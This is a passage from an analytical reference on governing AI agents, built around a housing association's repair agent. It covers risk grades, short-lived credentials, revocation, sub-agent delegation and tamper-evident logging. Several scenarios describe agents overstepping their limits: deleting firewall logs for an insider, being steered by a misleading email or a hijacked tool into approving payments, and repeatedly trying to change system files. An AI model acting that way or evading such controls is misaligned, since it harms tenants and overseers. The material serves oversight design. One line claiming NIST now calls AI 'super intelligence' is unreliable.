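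In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring agency from the model's internal activity. They divide agency into preference rigidity (how consistently the system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking) and goal persistence (how it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles). Simple classifiers would measure each quality, and software would adjust the model's internal activity until the measurement matched a target. Regulators could then set limits on agency for particular industries and a maximum for all agents.

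Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say that the approach still needs testing. Many deployers would also find it hard to apply, because they rent a model from a supplier and can't see its internal activity. A dormant agent has no internal activity to read. A score from earlier tests could help to grade an agent, but it would not show which accounts the agent can open now.

The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their intended purpose. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that a system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk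 uses in all its materials. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Under an amendment adopted in June, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider generally has to cooperate.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent's risk depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions. The risk often rises when someone gives the agent a new tool or puts it in a new setting, even if its purpose stays the same, but the Act's duties don't increase with the risk. In an experiment they describe, Anthropic had an agent run a vending machine. After improvements, it did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish for the machine.

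This criticism applies to any grade assigned to a product only once. If the housing association gives its repair agent access to tenants' rent accounts, the agent's purpose is still to arrange repairs and its model is unchanged, but it can do much more at three in the morning. A grade used to decide when an agent is active should therefore apply to a single deployment and change with that deployment's permissions.

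### A graded scheme

The scheme below is this reference's own synthesis, not taken from any law or published proposal. It grades an agent by how reversible its actions are, how far they reach, how fast it can act and what standing authority it has. The deployer considers the worst the agent could do with its current tools and credentials, regardless of its instructions, and answers three questions. The figures are examples.

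- **Reversibility:** Could the agent do something that the deployer could not fully undo within one working day?
- **Reach:** Do its credentials open the accounts or personal data of more than 100 people?
- **Speed:** Could it cause a loss of more than £5,000 before a person noticed and halted it?

Speed is the easiest of these to calculate. If the repair agent can place ten orders a minute at up to £200 each, and staff would take half an hour to notice, it could spend 10 × 30 × £200 = £60,000 before then. A limit of 20 orders a day would reduce that to £4,000, provided someone checks the orders daily.

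The number of "yes" answers sets the grade.

| Grade | "Yes" answers | States that count as active | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Executing | Renames files in a test folder with a backup |
| 2 | One | Executing and waiting | Books meeting rooms using the calendars of 300 staff |
| 3 | Two | Executing, waiting and dormant | Repair agent with a daily order limit |
| 4 | Three, or any risk of physical injury | Every state except stopped | Repair agent without a daily limit |

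Standing authority sets an upper limit on the grade. An agent whose credentials all expire at the end of each run can do nothing more until someone issues new ones, so its grade is at most 2 unless it could injure someone. A separate duty to cancel can cover orders and payments that are still pending.

For the repair agent, the answer on reversibility is "yes" because nobody can take back an email that sends one tenant's medical details to another. The answer on reach is also "yes" if its mailbox holds messages from all 4,000 tenants. If the association restricts its access to tenants with an open repair, and there are never more than 100 of them, the agent drops from grade 3 to grade 2 and no longer counts as active on quiet nights. A deployer can therefore shorten the active period by making the agent less dangerous, whereas splitting a long run into short ones changes only how the work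 is recorded.

Grade 4 continues after an agent stops being dormant, for example when an administrator has removed every trigger but left one key valid. For an agent that could do fast, widespread and lasting damage, it is worth keeping the active period open until no key is valid and the last payment has gone through or been cancelled.

The scheme counts "yes" answers, which gives each factor equal weight. This is convenient but has no other justification. Counting also ignores how severe a single action could be. An agent that adjusts one patient's insulin would get only one or two "yes" answers, so the scheme assigns grade 4 whenever there is any risk of physical injury. The line between waiting and dormant at grade 2 is also partly a matter of convenience, though a waiting run is easy to identify and somebody usually expects its result.

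### Objections from those who would have to comply

Companies could fairly complain that a risk-based definition includes too much. Most useful agents have valid credentials and armed triggers around the clock, so "active" might come to mean little more than "installed". The Illinois court's worry about drunk drivers applies here too, because a deployer gains nothing by letting an agent go dormant if every duty of an executing agent still applies. Grading reduces the problem, and so does choosing suitable duties for dormant agents. It makes sense to require that someone know a dormant grade 3 agent exists and be able to cut it off, but not that someone monitor it continuously.

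Grading also costs money. At an hour each, grading 500 agents takes 500 hours, and the company has to repeat part of that work whenever permissions change. It can avoid much of this work by grading sets of permissions instead of individual agents. If 300 of the agents have the same tools, credentials and limits and work in the same setting, one assessment can cover them all, though the answers on reach and speed should then cover what the 300 could do together. Grading will be expensive for a company that doesn't know what its agents have access to, though that lack of knowledge is a more serious problem than the expense.

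Uncertainty is the hardest objection to meet. A person who gets into a car to sleep can't know how a jury will weigh fourteen factors, and courts in Minnesota and New Mexico disagreed about nearly identical facts. More precise wording reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. According to Chasanow, Idaho defined control as being in the driver's position with the engine running or the car moving, but its courts still had to decide whether a man lying across both front seats was in the driver's position.

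Unlike the sleeping driver, an agent's deployer can settle the grade in writing beforehand. A rule could protect a deployer that answered the questions honestly and kept the evidence. If an inspector later disagreed about a borderline answer, the deployer would have to correct the grade but would face no penalty for the time before. Without this protection, cautious companies would put everything in grade 4. Because the protection may tempt careless companies to grade too low, the evidence should include the list of permissions from the account system as well as a description of what the agent is for.

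### Letting risk choose the events

A hybrid definition uses risk to decide which events open and close the active period, and then relies on records of those events. Nobody has to judge at three in the morning, or a year later in court, how dangerous the agent was at that moment. For the housing association, it could read like this:

1. The deployer records the agent's grade, and the answers behind it, before the agent receives its first credential. An agent without a recorded grade counts as grade 4.
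2. At grade 1, the active period covers each run except the time it spends waiting. At grade 2, it covers the whole run.
3. At grade 3, the period opens when the agent has both a valid credential and an armed trigger. It closes when no run is open and someone has removed every trigger, or every credential has expired or been revoked.
4. At grade 4, the period opens when the agent receives its first credential. It closes when the agent is stopped in the strict sense.
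5. The deployer grades the agent again before giving it a new tool, credential, spending limit or setting. A higher grade applies from the moment of the change. A lower one applies once the deployer has checked that the old access no longer works.
6. If the agent makes 50 changes to outside systems without a person reviewing them, it moves up one grade until someone does, unless it is already at grade 4.

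Item 6 is partly based on Osogami's proposal, but it uses the count to tighten supervision instead of stopping the agent. A badly chosen number then does less harm, because a long, harmless job can continue while someone reviews it.

Item 5 deals with the criticism that risk changes while the product stays the same. Suppose the repair agent is at grade 2, and at 11 a.m. the association gives it access to the rent accounts of all 4,000 tenants. The answer for reach is now "yes", as it already was for reversibility, so the agent moves to grade 3. It counts as active from 11 a.m., even if no email arrives until the evening.

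At grade 3, the association could still end the active period every night by letting the credentials expire at 6 p.m. and issuing new ones at 8 a.m. A tenant who emailed about a failed boiler at midnight would then have to wait until morning or ring the emergency number. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many such emails arrive and how much the association worries about an unsupervised agent with access to 4,000 people's data.

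An inspector who later reviews the agent can check the grade and the events separately. If the association recorded grade 2 but the agent's credentials clearly gave access to every tenant's account, the inspector can apply the grade 3 events from the day the agent received that access. The records needed for this come mostly from the account system and the scheduler, so they should exist even for nights when the agent did nothing and kept no log.

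## Permissions: what an agent may do, and when that authority ends

If the housing association withdraws the repair agent's credentials every night from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m., the agent still has full access for ten hours a day, even when only two tenants write. The permissions would last about as long as the active period if the association instead issued credentials for each run, limited them to what that run needs, and withdrew them when the run closed.

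In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including ASD's ACSC in Australia and CISA in the United States, advise organisations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also recommend limiting each permission to the resources, operations and times the agent needs. This advice is not law and sets no maximum lifetime for credentials, so whoever drafts a rule still has to choose one.

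The usual alternative is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person and has a password that works until someone changes it, so an agent that uses one has standing authority. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an imaginary organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these as the trusted agent's actions, which delays detection. If each run had its own credential, the attacker could have done only what the current run allowed, and only until that run ended.

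Short-lived credentials don't fix permissions that are too broad. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it can write to the whole file system, and it could have done so even if its credential had expired ten minutes later.

### A credential for one task, step by step

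A task credential is usually a token, a short piece of signed data that other systems can check. Suppose the tenant's email about the hot water arrives at 10:00.

1. Request: the harness asks the association's credential issuer for access and identifies the agent, the run and the type of task. The model plays no part in this, because a misleading email could persuade it to ask for too much.
2. Scope: the issuer looks up what a repair task allows, such as reading one building's service records, writing to one tenant and ordering parts for up to £200 each.
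3. Issue: the issuer signs a token that lists those permissions, names the agent and the run, and expires at 10:15.
4. Use: the harness attaches the token to each tool call. The receiving system checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token permits this particular action.
5. Expiry: the token stops working at 10:15. If the run closes at 10:06, the harness tells the issuer, which revokes the token early.
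6. Renewal: if the run is still open at 10:12, the harness asks for a new token. The issuer checks that the run really is open, that nobody has ordered it to stop and that the permissions are still right.

Step 5 needs both revocation and an expiry time. An expiry time doesn't depend on when the job is complete, so revocation is needed to end the permission at the closing event. The expiry time ends the permission if the harness crashes before reporting that event.

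The checks in step 6 matter more than the 15-minute limit. If the issuer renews every token automatically, the agent can still have access for a year. The harness also needs a lasting identity of its own to make requests, so some standing authority always remains, but it moves to the issuer, where the association can withdraw it in one place.

Some products already work this way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the identity platform Palo Alto Networks launched in May 2026 issues agents credentials for a single task and revokes them when the task ends. It is unclear how many organisations use such products. Garrett Gross, an executive at the security company Portnox, claims in SC Media that most agents run on static credentials, broad service accounts or permissions nobody has reviewed, but he gives no figures.

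### How long a stopped agent can keep acting

Once someone orders an agent to stop, the credential determines how long the agent could go on acting if it ignored the order or never received it:

E = x − s, if nobody can revoke the credential

E = min(r, x − s), if somebody can

- E is the longest time the agent can keep using the credential after the order.
- s is the time of the stop order, and x is the time at which the credential expires.
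- r is the longest time after the order that any system accepting the credential takes to find out about the revocation.

The formula assumes that the issuer refuses renewals from time s. If the agent holds several credentials, the largest E applies. The formula takes the minimum because expiry limits the damage from a slow revocation. Blycha and colleagues likewise note that a company that has not yet received a revocation stops relying on the credential when it expires.

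Suppose the association issues a token at 10:00 and orders the agent to stop at 10:05. The table compares a token lifetime of 15 minutes with one of 24 hours.

| Lifetime | Nobody can revoke it | Every system checks for revocations every 5 minutes | The parts supplier checks only once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |
| 24 hours | 23 hours 55 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 23 hours 55 minutes |

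At ten orders a minute and £200 an order, the agent could spend £20,000 in ten minutes and £2.87 million in 23 hours and 55 minutes. If every system checks promptly, the lifetime hardly matters. But a single slow system can restore the longer exposure, and in this case the slow system is the one that takes payment. An organisation that can't be sure the slowest system its agent uses will check promptly should therefore rely on short lifetimes.

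Systems can reduce r almost to zero by checking every request with a central service, as ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend. They warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an attacker can then exploit an outdated approval. If the central service fails, each system must either refuse every agent or trust the last answer it received. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, chooses refusal and allows an action only after every control that applies to it has confirmed it. This is safer for payments, but an outage would halt every agent in the organisation at once.

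Tallam built the core of the decision software and found that each decision took a few millionths of a second. Computation time is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, but Tallam did not test a complete system with live agents, where network delays would probably matter far more.

### Permissions while an agent waits, lies dormant or resumes

While the housing manager is in meetings until three, the agent doesn't need permission to order parts. The harness can let the token lapse at 10:15 and request a new one when the manager answers. Something must still receive that answer, but it can be a small program with no access to the supplier or the tenants' records.

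Her approval needs its own limits. If she approves one plumber's £340 quote, the new token should cover only that quote. In the system Blycha and colleagues propose, an approval releases only the exact action the person saw. An approval should also expire, since a quote she accepted in March may be a bad deal by June.

Dormant agents usually need even less access. The mail server could notify the harness of new messages, so the repair agent's inbox watcher would not need permanent access to the mailbox, and the agent would hold no credential between runs. A tenant who wrote at midnight about a failed boiler would still get help, because the message would start a run and the issuer would supply a token.

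The graded scheme caps most agents at grade 2 if their credentials expire after each run. But if any email automatically produces a new token, the agent has the same powers at any hour. The cap should apply only where issuing a new token requires a person's approval or a check that the request could realistically fail.

When an agent resumes, the harness should request fresh credentials and never reuse ones saved with the conversation. The association may have dropped the supplier at one o'clock, and an agent that resumes at three with a token from the morning would still be able to order from it. The harness should also request fresh credentials when an agent restarts after a crash. Blycha and colleagues report that OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in isolation, issues new credentials whenever it restarts an agent's environment and invalidates the old ones.

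### Sub-agents

An agent should not be able to give a sub-agent more authority than it has, or authority that lasts longer. Tallam builds this into the way a system calculates permissions. The system looks at the whole chain of delegation, from the person who started it to the sub-agent that now wants to act, and allows only what everyone in the chain may still do:

P(t) = P₁(t) ∩ P₂(t) ∩ … ∩ Pₙ(t)

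Pₖ(t) is the set of unexpired permissions that the k-th member of the chain holds at time t. ∩ means the overlap, so P(t) contains only permissions that appear in every set.

Suppose the repair agent may read service records, write to the tenant and order parts until 10:15. It launches a sub-agent to follow the delivery and gives it permission to write to the tenant until noon the next day. At 10:10 the two permissions overlap only on writing to the tenant, so the sub-agent can do that but can't order anything. At 10:16, if nobody has renewed the main agent's token, the permissions no longer overlap. The sub-agent's authority has ended without anyone having to find the sub-agent, even though its own permission appears to have a day left.

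In Tallam's tests of the core software, these calculations were correct in every trial, but they can be no more reliable than the record of the chain. ASD's ACSC and its partners would let agents delegate without approval only if the delegation has an explicit expiry time and a record of who granted what.

Here the rule could end the sub-agent's authority too early, because the pump ships tomorrow and the sub-agent is supposed to outlast the main loop. The association could keep renewing the main agent's token, but then the main agent could order parts for another day without needing to. Instead, the issuer should give the sub-agent its own token, which lets it read the delivery status and message one tenant until tomorrow evening. The issuer then has to record which run asked for the token, so that a stop order for that run revokes both tokens.

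Blycha and colleagues derive each sub-agent's credential from that of the agent that launched it, so revoking the first credential invalidates all the others. They acknowledge that this works only if the harness launches sub-agents through the software that issues derived credentials. Companies in the scheme would refuse to deal with a sub-agent launched any other way, because it would have no such credential, but it could still log in anywhere that accepts an old password it found in a settings file.

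### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, proposed by Blycha and colleagues, would register each AI agent against a legally responsible person or company and attach machine-readable contracts. Before the agent acts, a program called a legal interlock would check the action against those contracts, then allow, deny or forward it, or refer it to a person. The agent's business partners would also run interlocks, so both sides' interlocks would refuse an agent without valid authority.

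Under this architecture an agent can lose its authority without anyone revoking it, either because its credential expires or because it fails to "call home". A contract can require the agent to contact the system that holds its legal status at set intervals, with a stated tolerance for lateness. If the interval is ten minutes and the tolerance is five, an agent that last made contact at 10:00 loses its authority at 10:15.

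Calling home is useful when a stop order can't reach the agent, for instance because someone copied it to another machine or a network failed. It doesn't help with a forgotten agent, because the harness can keep calling home automatically for years. An expiry date that only a person can extend would end that agent's authority. The time an agent may go without contact also has to be longer than ordinary network faults, or properly working agents will lose their authority mid-task.

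If a contract between two companies requires notice, or allows time to fix a breach, the architecture enforces those periods before revocation takes effect. Such periods are normal in commerce, but the association can't wait for one to end while an agent is sending tenants' medical details to strangers. The contract should therefore exempt emergency stops.

The architecture is still a proposal. Blycha and colleagues say that supercomputer simulations are comparing the harm agents cause with and without it, and that a separate paper will report the results. They say the architecture would prevent particular failures, but describe these statements as design claims that still need a formal specification. The detailed protocol for one company to check another's agent is also future work.

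### When others can still rely on an expired agent

An agent whose token has expired can't log in, but it may still be able to commit the association to a purchase. The law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, distinguishes actual authority, which the principal has given, from apparent authority, which outsiders reasonably believe the agent has because of the principal's conduct.

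Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Blycha and colleagues cite section 3.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, and an English case of 1879, *Drew v Nunn*. In that case, a man led a trader to believe that someone could act for him, then became insane. His insanity ended the agent's actual authority, but he was still bound to the trader, who had no notice of it. Blycha and colleagues conclude that if a company presents an AI agent as authorised and later revokes that authority, it remains bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation.

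How courts would apply this to software is less certain than that conclusion suggests. As Blycha and colleagues note elsewhere, an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, but a court might well reach the same result by treating the agent's messages as the association's own. A drafter would be prudent to assume that the association will be bound.

Suppose the repair agent has ordered from the same supplier for a year. The association stops it at 10:05, and another order reaches the supplier at 10:20. If the supplier's system checks the token and refuses the order because the token expired at 10:15, no purchase takes place. If the supplier sees that the token has expired and ships anyway, it will struggle to show that it relied on the agent reasonably. But if the order came by ordinary email, as all the earlier ones did, the supplier had no token to check and no reason to doubt the agent's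 authority, and the association will probably have to pay.

The legal exposure can therefore last much longer than E. It ends for each business partner when that partner has notice, so a stop order should include a message to everyone the agent deals with. Sending one after every routine expiry would be absurd, but a contract can instead provide in advance that an order counts only if it carries a valid token. This also protects the supplier, which can safely ship any order that passes the check. Under Blycha and colleagues' scheme, the contract could also treat a recorded revocation as notice and specify who bears losses before that notice arrives. People outside the contract are harder to deal with, and legislation determines whether an entry in a public register would count as notice to them.

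### What short lifetimes cost

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working out how existing identity standards should apply to agents. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asked whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for a task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke keys. A fixed identity with temporary credentials seems better, because an inspector needs to connect an agent's runs on different days.

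NIST has since given similar advice. In August, it recommended short-lived and minimal credentials for agents that run only briefly, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese news report. In October, it published ten design principles, which include keeping access minimal, temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten, so nobody could comply today with a rule that required them in full. Searching for "SI agents" should bring up the current documents, since NIST now calls AI "super intelligence".

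NIST's advice for brief runs doesn't address long ones, where short token lifetimes create more chances for interruption. The longest of the research runs described earlier took 11.7 active hours, so it would have needed at least 46 renewals with 15-minute tokens. If one renewal in a thousand failed, the run would have had about a 4.5% chance of at least one interruption. An interruption is only annoying if the agent is reading papers, but it could leave records half changed if the agent is moving a database. A job that can't safely stop in the middle should get a token that lasts for the job's maximum length, with permissions narrow enough to make the longer lifetime an acceptable risk.

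Having a person approve all 46 renewals would be worse. According to @IT, NIST warns that people who face constant requests start approving them by reflex. One alternative it mentions is a "flight plan", in which a person approves the range of permitted actions beforehand. The issuer can then automatically renew tokens within that range, provided it still checks for stop orders, and ask a person only when the agent needs something outside the plan.

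Users who find the restrictions tiresome can easily get around them by giving the agent their own login. The agent then has all of the user's access for as long as the password works, and the log can't show which of them acted. The procurement scenario starts with the same wish to avoid friction. Neither example shows how often people respond to short-lived permissions by granting broader access, but the temptation is obvious, and a rule that ignores it may lengthen the period of exposure instead of shortening it.

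Limits on what a credential allows can partly reduce the need for short lifetimes. If the supplier enforces a maximum of 20 orders a day at £200 each, the 24-hour token from the example could cost the association at most £8,000 after the stop order, because the remaining time spans two days' limits. Without the maximum, it could cost £2.87 million. Cutting the lifetime to 15 minutes would save at most another £4,000, and the association might reasonably decide that this isn't worth the interruptions. A daily limit on messages wouldn't protect tenants' personal data in the same way, because a single message can do the damage and any limit above zero would allow one.

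## Logging: what to record, from when to when, and for how long to keep it

If a message with one tenant's medical details reaches another tenant, the housing association will want to know which run sent it, who had authorised the agent to write to tenants, and whether the same run wrote to anyone else. It can answer those questions only from a log that was already running when the message was sent.

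### Two periods in one article of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act uses two periods. Every high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system" (European Commission, *Article 12*). A remote biometric identification system, which might match faces in street-camera footage against a police database, must also record the date and time each use starts and ends. The repair agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that filters job applications or scores people for credit generally is. A drafter may also want to borrow from the article for agents that are not high-risk.

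Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* takes "lifetime" to mean the time from deployment to decommissioning, across all releases. This definition suits agents because it includes the weeks when they are dormant. The log has to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of systems already on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring. A substantial modification can happen between runs, for example when an administrator gives the recruitment agent a new tool. But outside biometric identification, the article lists the purposes of logging but not the fields to record, so an engineer can't tell from it whether to log the start of a run.

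"Each use" works for a police officer who starts a search, looks at the matches and closes it, but it is hard to apply to an agent that starts by itself. The association's use of the repair agent might have started in March, when someone set up the inbox watcher, and never ended. It might start again with each email, although nobody at the association does anything at that moment. Or it might cover only the few minutes in which the housing manager handles an approval request, in which case a run at two in the morning is not a use and the log would not record its start or end. A drafter who borrows this rule should replace "each use" with "each run", as in the housing association's example definition.

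### How long to keep the logs

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires. Providers have a matching duty under Article 19, also with a six-month minimum, according to Help Net Security.

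These logging duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but moved their application to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For those products, the European Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where product law already protects people equally well.

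A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly. Agents may soon lose this exemption, since developers often replace the model or add tools, but it is debatable whether such changes count as "significant". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Article 26 sets a length for the retention period but no starting point. The simplest choice is to delete each entry six months after the harness writes it, but this can remove the beginning of a long job before the job ends. It can also remove the cause of a later mistake. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, argue that logs may have to outlast the agent, because harm can appear late and because a user can start another agent with the first one's memory. A rule could take this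 into account as follows:

K = max(c, e, m) + 6 months

- K is the earliest date on which the deployer may delete the run's log.
- c is the date on which the run closes.
- e is the date on which its last pending effect completes.
- m is the last date on which another run uses notes that this run saved.

Suppose a run closes on 10 January, the association pays for the pump on 9 February, and the agent last uses its note about the boiler on 3 September. The association would keep the log until 3 March of the following year. If it counted from the close of the run, it would delete the log on 10 July, and nobody could find out in September where the note came from. The drawback is that the association could never delete the log of a note in constant use. It would be enough to apply m only to the entries that show how the note came about.

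Six months is also short compared with the period in which the records may be needed. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, supervises agents whose provider also developed the underlying model, among others. Under the omnibus, it can penalise an infringement up to five years later. It can order a company to retain data, but such an order can't recover data deleted in month seven. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* points out that lawsuits and audits follow their own timetables rather than the Act's, and that the user's and the provider's records of the same agent may expire at different times.

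### What an outsider needs to reconstruct a run

An inspector who was not there should be able to tell from the records when the active period began and ended, what the agent did during it, and who had allowed it. The table lists a minimum set of records and who can see each one when an organisation runs its own harness with a rented model.

| Record | What to write down | Model's supplier | Deployer | Tool's operator |
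|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening event | Time, run number, versions of model and harness | Sees a first call, often without knowing it is the first | Yes | No |
| Trigger | The message, schedule or event, and who set it up | Only what the harness passes on | Yes | Only if the tool sent it |
| Authorising person | Who approved what; when the request appeared and when the answer came | Rarely | Yes | Only if the credential names the person |
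| Credential | Its number, permissions and expiry, but never the secret itself | No | Yes | Yes, for its own tool |
| Each tool call | Request, time and result | The model's request, and the result if the harness returns it | Yes | Its own calls, and what they changed |
| Delegation | Which run launched the sub-agent, and with what permissions | Separate calls with no link between them | Yes, if its harness launched the sub-agent | Only if the credential shows the chain |
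| Closing event | Time, reason, and any tool job still running | No | Yes | No |
| Completion of pending effects | Time and outcome | No | Only if someone reports it | Yes |

The idea of dividing the log comes from Chan and colleagues. In their scheme, the deployer logs certain inputs and outputs of the agent, possibly only those above some level of significance, while a tool's provider logs the requests to its own service. The deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affects the agent, and the tool provider's log is better for understanding what the tool did. However, they define the deployer as whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users, which can include a company that only rents out a model. When the association runs the harness itself, two organisations share that role, so the table has three columns instead of their two.

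Two logs of the same action are useful because they can differ. Suppose the harness orders a pump, receives no answer for 30 seconds, records a failure and tries again. The association's log shows one failed order and one successful order, while the parts supplier's log shows that both orders went through.

The two times in the row for the authorising person come from a model essay in ComplexDiscovery's tutorial. If an organisation records who approved an action but not how long the request was on the screen, it can prove that a person approved the action, but not that they had time to read the request. The essay also calls an agent's log the first draft of its operator's defence. The tutorial's cross-examination of that claim removes the suggestion of bad faith but keeps the more useful point that somebody designed the log, so an inspector should also ask to see the design.

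Some agent frameworks already logged certain actions when Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024. Since then, OpenTelemetry has given such records common names, and the law has begun to address logs split among several companies. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models and tools must specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The omnibus rewords this rule and makes a breach punishable by a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt. The agreement is the obvious place to settle who keeps which records and for how long, because Articles 19 and 26 do not require a tool's operator to keep logs unless it is also a provider or deployer.

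Without an agreement to keep one, the supplier may have no log of the run. Chan and colleagues found cloud companies that promised some customers not to log their use of a model. Google, one of these companies, kept even its short-term logs for only 72 hours. These practices protect business secrets, but they leave the deployer's log as the only full account of the run.

### Telling a quiet weekend from a broken log

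Suppose the repair agent's log has an entry at 18:40 on Friday and the next at 8:05 on Monday. The log would look the same whether no tenant wrote all weekend or the logging program crashed on Saturday and the agent then sent 60 unrecorded messages.

A periodic status record can distinguish a dormant agent from a logging failure. Every 15 minutes, a small program outside the agent records whether a run is open, which triggers are armed and which credentials are valid, even if nothing has happened. An unbroken series means that the logging worked and the agent was dormant, while a missing entry marks a gap. This matters less for a car's event recorder, because a parked car usually doesn't move until someone drives it.

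However, an agent could finish a job in the fifteen minutes between two status records while its logging was off, since the median turn in the Copilot data lasted about a minute. Each record should therefore include running totals from systems the agent doesn't control, such as the number of credentials issued and the number of model calls on the supplier's bill. If the number of credentials issued rises from 412 to 413 between 2:00 and 2:15 and the log shows no run, the log is missing a run.

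These records need little storage. One every 15 minutes makes 35,040 a year for each agent, which at 200 bytes each is about 7 megabytes. An organisation with 500 agents would need about 3.5 gigabytes a year.

Numbering log entries in an unbroken sequence, as *Right to History* (described below) does, also makes a deletion from the middle obvious. But numbering can't reveal an event that the program never logged. The system in that paper also records a "tick" at fixed intervals as part of how it rations what agents may do, and these ticks could double as status records.

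A rule also has to specify how to treat gaps in the log. The example definition for the housing association treats a run with no recorded close as open until the deployer shows otherwise, and an unexplained gap could likewise count as active time. A deployer can explain some gaps with other evidence. If the agent's log stopped at midnight but the credential issuer's log shows that the agent had no valid credential between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., the gap matters little. For planned maintenance, an entry before logging stops and another when it resumes are enough if both name the person responsible.

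### Showing that nobody changed the log

Article 12 doesn't mention tampering. Help Net Security argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it without leaving a trace. This goes too far, at least for the United States, where courts admit routine business records from interested parties unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. (The article's writer is developing a product that signs agents' logs.) Still, an organisation will find it much easier to use its log as evidence if it can prove that the log is unaltered.

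The usual method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data changes the fingerprint completely. Each entry's hash includes the hash before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ rₖ)

Here rₖ is the k-th record, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone edits record 3, h₃ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. An attacker who controls the whole log can recompute every hash, so someone outside has to hold a recent one for comparison, which they can do without learning anything about the records.

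*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses a related structure called a Merkle tree, which also protects the public logs of website certificates. The software hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. To prove that a record belongs to the log, its owner needs to show only one hash for each level of the tree. A log of 10,000 records has 14 levels, so at 32 bytes per hash the proof takes 448 bytes. The association could use this method to prove one tenant's entry to an inspector without handing over everyone else's.

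Zhang writes about agents that run on a person's own computer, where no company keeps a central log. He argues that people have a right to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their hardware. His software, PunkGo, sits between the agent and the log. In tests, it handled about 400 actions a second and typically added no more than 1.3 milliseconds to each. When Zhang changed the third of five records directly in storage, its hash no longer matched.

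The system slows as the log grows, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because filling the log took too long. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would reach that size in 100 days, well within a six-month retention period. The system would probably still work at that point, but more slowly.

PunkGo's log has more serious gaps for reconstructing an active period. It omits actions that the software refuses. When Zhang tested it with 20 actions, five of which broke the agent's limits, the log showed only the other 15. Zhang left refusals out deliberately and suggests recording them as an option, but an inspector would surely want to know that an agent had tried five times to change system files. The log also depends on what the agent reports. The agent runs a command and then submits the result, and PunkGo checks the form of the submission but not whether it is true. A command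 that the agent ran but never reported would presumably leave no entry.

On personal hardware, the person with the most control over the log may also have the most reason to change it. Zhang acknowledges that a user with full administrative access can stop PunkGo, alter the records and rebuild the hash tree. This matters little if the user only wants to know what an agent did to her own files, but it matters a lot to a neighbour whose bank account the agent emptied. If the computer sent its latest top hash to an outside service every hour, the user could no longer change records more than an hour old without being detected. PunkGo can export such hashes, but outside checking is not yet in place. Even if it were, the user could run a second agent with no log.

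Zhang also suggests that individuals could use the software to comply with Article 12 by themselves. Many would not have to keep logs under Article 26, because the Act's definition of a deployer, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, excludes personal, non-professional activity. A woman whose agent sorts her own email becomes a deployer only when she also uses it professionally, for example to filter job applicants for her small business.

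### The unfinished standards and an American bill

Two draft standards are meant to fill in the details that Article 12 leaves out, and their late arrival is one reason given in the omnibus for postponing the rules. One is the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). It went to a vote from November 2025 to February 2026, and the final draft entered its ballot on 28 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. Anyone who plans to rely on it should check the ballot result.

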